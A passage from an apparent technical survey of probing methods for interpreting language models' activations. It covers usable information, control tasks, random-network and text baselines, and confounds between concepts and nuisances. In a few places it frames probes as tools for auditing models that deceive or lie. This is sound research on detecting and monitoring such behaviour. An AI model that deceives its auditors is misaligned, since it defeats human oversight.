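Suppose three fair bits determine a label with eight possible values. The baseline contains the first two bits, one layer of a network contains only the third, and another layer contains only the first. Subtracting the baseline's information from each layer's gives both layers a score of 1 − 2 = −1 bit, although only the layer with the third bit adds information the baseline lacks.

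Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed a solution in *Conditional probing*, which is to give the baseline B to both probes:

I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

One probe takes the baseline and a row of zeros as input, and the other takes the baseline and the representation. In the example with three bits, the layer containing the third bit now scores 1 bit and the layer containing the first scores zero.

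Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two contextual layers. With ordinary subtraction, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits more about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second provided 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the two layers was therefore in information that the word vectors already supplied. For grammatical relations, the decline shrank proportionally less, from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

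In an audit, the baseline could be a conversation's transcript. Conditional probing would then measure how much a model's activations reveal about deception beyond what the same kind of probe could get from the transcript.

### Description length probing

Usable information depends on the best probe in the family, regardless of how much data it takes to find that probe. Two representations can have the same usable information even if a probe needs a hundred examples to learn the concept from one and a million from the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that also accounts for how much data the probe needs.

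Voita and Titov treat probing as a communication problem. A sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, the number of bits needed for each label would be −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives it. Since the receiver does not have the probe, the sender must also use bits to communicate it, and Voita and Titov describe two ways to do this.

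The variational code includes the cost of the probe's weights directly. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β. The code length is

KL(β‖α) + the average cost of the labels under β

Weights that can vary without harming the predictions are cheap, because the sender does not have to specify them precisely.

The online code transmits labels without sending any probe weights. The sender transmits a small block of labels without compression, and both sides train identical probes on it. The sender uses its probe to encode the next block, then both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and a probe eventually reaches a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits per label on each of two representations. If it needs 10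 examples to reach this level on the first, the code length is 10 + 990 × 0.2 = 208 bits. If it is no better than guessing on the second until it has seen 500 examples, the code length is 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits.

Voita and Titov tried both codes on ELMo with real part-of-speech tags and with fake ones, made by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. On the word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate for the fake tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. At the first contextual layer, the gap in code length was much larger, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the fake ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the fake tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

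The two codes sometimes rank models differently. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second contextual layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code was clearly shorter (55 kilobits against 65).

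Description length probing is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers still have to choose which family of probes to consider, and that the penalty for complexity plays a similar role to the choice of V. The penalty matters less in larger data sets, where the bits needed to describe the probe are spread over more labels.

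### The case for linear probes

Alain and Bengio reasoned that a network's last layer can only take weighted sums of its inputs, so the earlier layers have to represent the answer in a form that weighted sums can extract. On this view, a linear probe measures how close a layer is to that form. A linear probe is also less able than a nonlinear one to work out a concept from other features, so its success is easier to attribute to the representation.

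*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) cites this second advantage as a reason for using linear probes to study how models track directions and angles. Non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. With both kinds of probe, accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose until layer 20 and then fell. Belinkov found a few earlier studies in which complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in the same order as simpler ones. He calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and notes that other measures can reverse the ranking.

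Many researchers also appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025. They argue that the claim that some features are linear is almost impossible to falsify, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of those features. A testable version has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data set. They also found that the mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, but experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

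Some features have a different shape. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If an activation held only a position on this circle, a linear probe could separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it could not separate Monday and Thursday, which are not.

### The case for expressive probes

The main argument for more expressive probes is that a linear probe can miss information that the model has and uses. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and capture each other's by flipping them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or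 white.

Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. That is not much better than recognising every empty square and guessing the colours of the rest, which would give an error of about 26% because about 53% of squares were occupied. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when they applied it to an untrained network, so it could not reconstruct the board from just any encoding of the moves. They also edited the activations so that the probe would report a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match.

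*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes succeed when each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on this label, compared with 75% on colour. The best non-linear probe for colour reached 98.7%, so a researcher who used only linear probes for colour would have wrongly concluded that the model barely tracked it.

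*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why this label suits the model better. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, not on their colour. Working out a disc's colour requires combining two facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, and white otherwise, which makes colour an instance of the two-bit example in a trained network.

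The Othello results therefore support both sides. The non-linear probe correctly showed that the model tracks the board, even though the researchers had chosen an awkward label. But its success did not show that the model represents colour itself, because the probe could combine the two facts on its own. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a large gap between linear and non-linear probes as a sign of non-linear representation. In Othello, the gap arose because the label was one computational step away from a feature that the model represented linearly.

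Auditors could face the same problem with lies. When a model answers a yes-or-no question, it lies if the answer it gives differs from the answer it believes. A linear probe could fail to detect lies even if both answers were linearly readable. A more expressive probe could detect them by comparing the two answers, even if the model had no representation of lying. That might be good enough for a lie detector, but it would not establish claim 2, that the probe's success comes from the representation rather than from the probe's own computation.

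### Polynomial probes

Lee and Kondor offer a principled way to go beyond linear probes. Two models with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an affine transformation, which may stretch, rotate or shift the space. Lee and Kondor argue that what a family of probes can read should not depend on which of these equivalent coordinates a model uses. They prove that any family that meets this condition and has finitely many degrees of freedom must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1, and quadratic probes come next.

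They tested quadratic probes on subject–verb agreement, where the label depends on whether two words match in grammatical number. They first trained linear probes for various properties of each word in three small Pythia models, then trained further probes to predict agreement from the resulting scores. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. Quadratic probes limited to a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. Unrestricted quadratic probes overfitted and reached 0.82 to 0.87.

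However, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences, so that the probe could not rely on which sentence they came from. The model had never processed the two words together, so it could not have computed whether they agreed. The experiment shows that grammatical number is easy to read from each word, and that a quadratic probe can compare the two.

### The architectural bottleneck principle

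*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the model component that reads the activations, so that the probe's score measures how much information about the concept that component could extract. This means using a linear probe for the final layer of a language model and possibly a more powerful one for earlier layers.

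They applied the principle to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer. An attention head compares the activations r_i and r_j of two tokens by computing

score(i, j) = (K r_i)·(Q r_j)

where K and Q are matrices of learned weights. It then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The probe was a new attention head, which Pimentel and colleagues trained to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. These links form the sentence's syntax tree.

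An average English sentence contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, and 82% and 89% from two related models. It did not find comparable amounts in an untrained network. A more restricted probe, with K and Q set equal, extracted at most 23 bits. The percentages are approximate because the 31.2-bit total was itself estimated with a neural network.

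These figures are upper limits on what one attention head could use. When Pimentel and colleagues examined the heads that BERT had learned, none produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The model might use the syntactic information through several heads or not use it at all, so the result does not establish claim 4.

The principle also doesn't specify which component to copy. In the two-bit example, a copy of the final layer extracts nothing from a and b. But each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which can compute ab as max(0, a + b − 1), so a probe with this form would extract the full bit. Copying a single component may also underestimate what several later layers could extract together, but a copy of all of them would be a very expressive probe.

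### Naming the family and the baseline

The two-bit example shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The table gives the usable information about whether a and b differ, beyond what the baseline provides.

| Representation | Baseline | Logistic probes | Quadratic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | none | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, b, ab) | none | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (a, b, ab) | (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

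The layer that adds ab appears to account for all of the probes' ability to read out the label when the probes are logistic, but it contributes nothing when they are quadratic, because quadratic probes could already multiply a and b. Both results are correct, so saying that a layer "encodes" the label is incomplete unless we also specify the family of probes and the baseline.

Belinkov finds that researchers often described good probing results with terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. He concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but that better controls and measures allow relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted. He also describes a compromise by Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, who proposed reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities instead of choosing one.

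Hewitt and colleagues treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. They found that, on a standard collection of English text, ELMo's second contextual layer gives linear probes 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond what the model's fixed word vectors provide.

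## Controls that measure the probe's own contribution

Claim 2 requires ruling out that a probe succeeds because of its own training rather than what the network has learned. Limiting the probe to a weighted sum is not enough, because even a linear probe can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels or pick up patterns already obvious in the input text. Researchers therefore use several controls to estimate how well a probe would do if the network had learned nothing.

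### How many labels a linear probe can fit

A linear probe on activations of d numbers has d + 1 adjustable quantities, the d weights and the offset. To fit n training examples perfectly, it is enough to solve n equations:

w·h_i + b = y_i

Here y_i is 1 if example i has the label and −1 if it does not. When n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position (in two dimensions, no three points lie on a line), these equations have a solution for every possible labelling. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labels for up to 4,097 such examples, even labels chosen by coin flips. A perfect fit to 2,000 training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the label.

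With more examples, some labellings become impossible. The number that a linear probe can fit is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

out of 2^n, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The two-bit example has four activations of two numbers each, so a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it cannot fit are "a and b differ" and "a and b match". With 4,096 numbers, it can still fit half of all labellings of 8,194 examples.

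Testing on new examples exposes this kind of memorisation if each example's label is random, because the training labels then don't help predict the test labels. But a probe can also memorise labels for items that recur, such as words. Most words in a test set also appear in the training set, so a probe that has memorised that "dog" is a noun will label "dog" correctly in a new sentence.

### Control tasks

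In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of this memorisation a probe can do. They devised the fake part-of-speech tags that Voita and Titov later used to test their codes. Each word gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. What it memorises carries over to the test set, where the best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

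A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but those with hidden layers are far better at memorising. The second probe could have reached a high score by memorising, so its score is weak evidence of anything else. Its selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that only 4.5 points of its accuracy come from ELMo. Hewitt and Liang raised this probe's selectivity to 16.6 by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly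 switching off some of their inputs during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it separately detected that the word was a name and that it ended like a plural, then combined the two. The non-linear Othello probe may likewise have combined two facts to get a disc's colour.

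Pimentel and colleagues, who prefer to measure gain over a context-free representation, argued that selectivity relies on a control task too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had ranked it the most selective. One explanation is that control accuracy also depends on how well the representation identifies the word it came from. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first contextual layer but only 65.2% at the second.

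Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, which include most of what an auditor looks for. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels of individual examples. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that combines activations from many tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88.0% accuracy, while the same probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, close to guessing. No probe can predict random labels on new examples, however much it computes, so this control mainly detects mistakes such as test data leaking into training. The paper therefore concludes too much when it takes this result as a sign that the probe reads out information and does no extra computation of its own.

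A better control attaches random labels to whatever the probe might be memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control gives each position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so position cannot explain all of their success.

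In their study of Hex, Lovering and colleagues kept each board's label but scrambled its cells, using the same random rearrangement for every board. A scrambled board holds the same information as the original but makes no sense as a Hex position. If a probe does better on AlphaZero's activations for real boards than for scrambled ones, the difference reflects how AlphaZero processes Hex positions.

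High selectivity suggests that the probe has not simply memorised its answers. Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but a probe that detects praise for the food instead of praise for the service could be just as selective.

### Untrained networks

Another way to find out what training contributed is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) did this with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted parts of speech. The last row shows the accuracy of always guessing each word's most common tag.

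| Source of the prediction | All probe training data | 1% of probe training data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Untrained network | 93.7% | 74.5% |
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9% | 81.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the trained one. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's activations preserved the identities of neighbouring words, so the probe could memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from an activation, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. With 1% of the data, there were too few combinations for the probe to memorise, and the trained network's lead grew to 20 points.

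Large language models show a similar pattern. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for small sets of activation values that detect particular features. The average score was 0.80 in Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 in a copy with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.84 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Similar tokens start with similar vectors, and random layers preserve some of this similarity.

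One random network gives a single comparison, while many give a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares each probe score with the scores from B random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

When probes predicted whether a film review was positive, every layer of the trained BERT model did well above guessing, but none could be distinguished from the layers of 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers could be distinguished from the random ones. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's later layers were clearly better than the random ones.

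A high score on a random network undermines the claim that the trained network learned to represent the concept. The trained network may still contain the information and use it, since a model can use information that was already in its input embeddings. Probes can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. They conclude that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained network.

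The same control would be useful for Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, because random layers might carry forward enough of the earlier instruction for a probe to tell the two versions apart.

### Baselines from the text alone

Some controls need no access to the network's layers. The most common is a text classifier based on TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these weighted frequencies, as a linear probe does from activations.

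*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several baselines for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe on layer 11 beats guessing and shuffled labels by more than 50 points, but it beats word counts by 9 points, and only those 9 points can be due to the network's processing.

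The lead varies a lot between concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for probes that sort questions into six levels of difficulty, against 73% for TF-IDF. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found leads in AUROC of only 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama. Lee and Kondor found that TF-IDF alone had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It did worse on sentiment, where word counts miss the meaning of phrases like "not bad".

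These comparisons depend on how good the text classifier is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the best of four classifiers, including one based only on prompt length. Activations hold no information that the text lacks, so a probe that beats all four has found information in a form that simple text classifiers cannot extract. A probe that only matches TF-IDF might still detect something more abstract that coincides with the wording.

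*Structured but Silent* (2026) separates these possibilities with 220 queries whose wording suggests they need one capability when they need another. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on these, while the stronger text baselines reached about 62%.

### A model that always answers yes

If the label concerns the answer to a question, the model's own answer probabilities are another baseline. This baseline matters for the common claim that models know more than they show, because the evidence for that claim is that probes are more accurate than the models' answers.

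In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 different logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of only 0.759.

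They then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO just before it converts scores into probabilities. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, as it was in all 1,200 cases. The margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. It therefore accounts for about 83% of the gap in AUROC between the uninformative answers and the probe.

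Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures that Villuri and colleagues had not used to choose the threshold. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin close to zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while largely preserving the margin's ranking of the conclusions. In larger models, the probe's lead over the margin was even smaller, at 0.010 in Qwen3-4B and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B.

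The margin is also better evidence for claim 2 than the probe is. Nobody trained a classifier to produce it, so its success must come from the model. The probe's remaining lead of 0.076 in the smallest model could reflect information missing from the output, or something the probe learned to compute.

Villuri and colleagues also removed the premises from the prompt to check whether the probe was judging logic. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. In those cases, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

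To remove plausibility altogether, they asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The false answers were the correct answers to other questions, and a probe that saw only the answer did no better than chance. The model again always said YES. On short paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin explains less than half of the probe's advantage over the model's answers. On longer paths, both were close to chance. A shifted threshold mainly explains the result on the logic task, but it does not explain every case in which a probe beats a model's answers. All of these models had at most 8 billion parameters. None had been trained to lie, and auditors most need to know what hidden layers add for models that have been.

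Probes can look even better when the model writes its answer freely. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and trained probes to predict whether they were correct. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probes did. In Qwen3-4B, the features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness, against 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

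Labeling answers by keyword can make this worse. If an answer counts as correct when it contains enough of the right keywords, the label depends partly on length and wording, and a probe can predict it from those. With such labels, probes and surface features did about equally well (0.856 and 0.870). Villuri and colleagues say these effects reproduce published probing results. However, they reproduced the pattern on their own tasks and did not rerun the earlier experiments, so some of the probes in those experiments may still outperform surface features.

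### Correcting for the search

Researchers usually try many layers, token positions and probe settings and report the best result. Unless they correct for the number of attempts, that result may be due to chance. The paper on dead salmon is named after a 2009 example from neuroscience, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses that didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

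Nested cross-validation keeps a lucky choice of layer or settings from inflating the probe's score. The researcher divides the data into several parts and sets one aside for testing. They choose the layer and settings by splitting the remaining parts again, then score the chosen probe once on the part they set aside. They repeat this with each part in turn. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that this cannot correct wrong labels or a split that puts related examples on both sides. For example, pairs of statements about the same topic have to stay on the same side of each split.

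Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the best score more in some studies than in others. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers networks that process brain recordings, the inflation averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output only because the layer was chosen on the test data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found an inflation of at most 0.010 for probes that detect a language model's false statements. Villuri and colleagues' scores changed by no more than 0.001.

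A permutation test can show whether the best result of a search is better than luck would produce. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies one to a truth probe chosen as the best across 29 layers. The test randomly swaps the labels "true" and "false" within each pair of statements, repeats the whole search and records the best score. None of the 200 runs matched the real result, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

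A shuffle test has to repeat the search for the best candidate in every shuffle, not just shuffle after the choice is made. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compared the two methods on data with no effect to find, where a test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 24% when the shuffling came after the choice among eight candidates, and 4% when each shuffle repeated the choice.

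### What to report with a probe's accuracy

A reader can judge claim 2 only if a report gives the scores of both the probe and its baselines on the same test examples.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random labels fixed for each word, position or other recurring feature | The probe memorised its answers |
| The same probe on networks with random weights | Training did not produce the information |
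| A probe on input embeddings and the best of several text classifiers | The wording gives the label away |
| The model's answer probabilities, with a fitted threshold | The output already shows what the probe found |
| Nested cross-validation, or a permutation test that repeats the search | The best layer was lucky |

Not every control applies to every probe. Comparing a probe with the model's answer probabilities is relevant only if the model is answering a question about the label, and a random-label control requires a recurring feature to assign the labels to. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest text baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with four baselines, one of which uses only surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation.

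Most of these controls take little compute. A text classifier does not need the model, and a probe trained on shuffled labels can reuse stored activations. Random networks require running the inputs through each one, but 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the trained network scores higher than all of them.

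## Changed inputs that separate a concept from its correlates

Claim 3 is that a probe tracks the concept itself and not a correlate. A held-out test cannot check this if the correlate accompanies the concept as often in the test data as it did in training. Researchers therefore test probes on texts they have edited so that only the concept or only the correlate changes, or on examples they have collected in which the usual correlation is reversed.

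### Discriminant validity

In Klein's earlier example, the score T + 0.5N ranks examples as well as T does, although it also depends on the nuisance N. The same is true of T + aN for any a between 0 and 1, and flipping N changes this score by a.

Klein measures this dependence on real probes by editing texts so that only the nuisance changes. He calculates nuisance sensitivity by dividing the average change in the score by the average gap between positives and negatives, which he measures on data where the concept and nuisance are uncorrelated. In the example, the change is a and the gap is 1, so the sensitivity is a. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept does.

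The idea comes from psychological testing, where a test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports interpreting its score as a measure of a particular trait. Convergent evidence shows that the score rises and falls with the trait. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not depend on related traits when the trait itself is held fixed. For example, an arithmetic test made of long word problems may predict arithmetic grades well and still partly measure reading. A probe's AUROC is convergent evidence, and it can be perfect even when discriminant evidence is poor.

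### Why a probe uses a correlate it does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use the nuisance even when the concept's features alone can classify every training example correctly. They assumed that an activation keeps the concept's features separate from all others, and that training maximises the margin, the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches this maximum-margin solution on such data if training runs long enough.

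Four examples are enough to show the effect.

| Example | Concept feature | Nuisance feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | positive |
| B | 3 | −1 | positive |
| C | −1 | −1 | negative |
| D | −3 | 1 | negative |

A probe that uses only the concept feature classifies all four examples correctly, with A and C at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two features also classifies all four correctly. It gives A and B a score of 2 and C and D a score of −2, so every example is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 from its boundary. Maximising the margin therefore gives the nuisance feature as much weight as the concept feature. If an edit changes A's nuisance feature from 1 to −1, A's score falls from 2 to 0, and the probe can no longer classify it.

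The nuisance agrees with the label in A and C and disagrees in B and D, so it does not predict the label overall. But Kumar and colleagues' condition requires only that it predict the label among the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary. This condition can hold even when the data set is balanced so that the nuisance is equally common among positives and negatives.

The result also affects attempts to delete a concept from a network. Null-space removal trains a probe for the unwanted concept, subtracts each activation's component along the probe's direction, and repeats. In the example, one step turns A and C into (0, 0), B into (2, −2) and D into (−2, 2). The concept can still be read from B and D, but a classifier that used only the nuisance feature can no longer classify A or C. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the first step always damages features unrelated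 to the concept, later steps cannot repair them, and enough steps can erase everything.

They checked this on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, because it had never varied in their training data. Removing the concept should not have affected them. But for a classifier that recognises contradictions, removing the concept "contains a negation word" reduced accuracy to chance whenever the labels for contradiction and negation were correlated. For two classifiers of tweets, removing the author's gender or race reduced accuracy to less than 60%. Stopping the removal early could leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept. In a synthetic data set where the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the 27th iteration. By then, changing the concept in the text changed the classifier's probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.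 This is also a problem for researchers who remove a concept to test whether a model uses it.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein measured how much a correlate matters in practice, which Kumar and colleagues' theorem does not establish. He used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in the four settings below. For each setting, he trained 70 probes, using three standard methods at seven layers, on texts where the nuisance agreed with the concept 90% of the time. He then selected the probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, with AUROCs within 0.01 of its score. The last two columns give the range of nuisance sensitivity among these probes.

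| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

At the top of this range, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. In the biographies, 65 of the 70 probes on Qwen were equivalent in accuracy, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Accuracy did not indicate which probe was better, since its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Testing the response to the concept did not identify the better probes either,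 because all of the most accurate restaurant probes responded fully when an edit changed the opinion of the service.

These figures are reliable only if the edits change nothing but the nuisance. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept an edit only if two models judged that the concept had stayed the same, though one of these judges was the model that had written the biography and product-review edits. He compared the results with those of placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06. The filter is imperfect. Two more models reviewed a sample of accepted negation edits, and judged that 12% and 22% of them, respectively, had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. Klein's ranking of the probes was much the same with and without the filter.

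### Better training data and a better selection rule

A probe's nuisance sensitivity could reflect how the model associates two attributes, or only how the researcher assembled the training set. The product reviews help separate these explanations. In natural reviews, negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein made both nuisances agree with the label 90% of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The probes relied at least as much on first-person words, which have no natural connection with sentiment, so the sensitivity came from the training set.

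Decorrelating the training data, so that the nuisance was equally common among positives and negatives, removed most of the effect. The best probes' net sensitivity then stayed within 0.08 of zero in three of the settings. The restaurant reviews were again harder. On Qwen, individual food edits still moved the service score up or down by a median of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebos. Klein found that the directions for service and food opinions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A probe for one opinion will therefore partly measure the other, even with balanced data.

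Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for probes in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly pairs of these concepts were correlated in training. The probes separated the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. Klein's results are broadly compatible with this. His probes were far less sensitive at 70% agreement, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, than at 90%, which corresponds to 0.8. But some of the best restaurant probes on Qwen still had a sensitivity of 0.54 at 70% agreement, so a correlation below 0.5 is not always safe.

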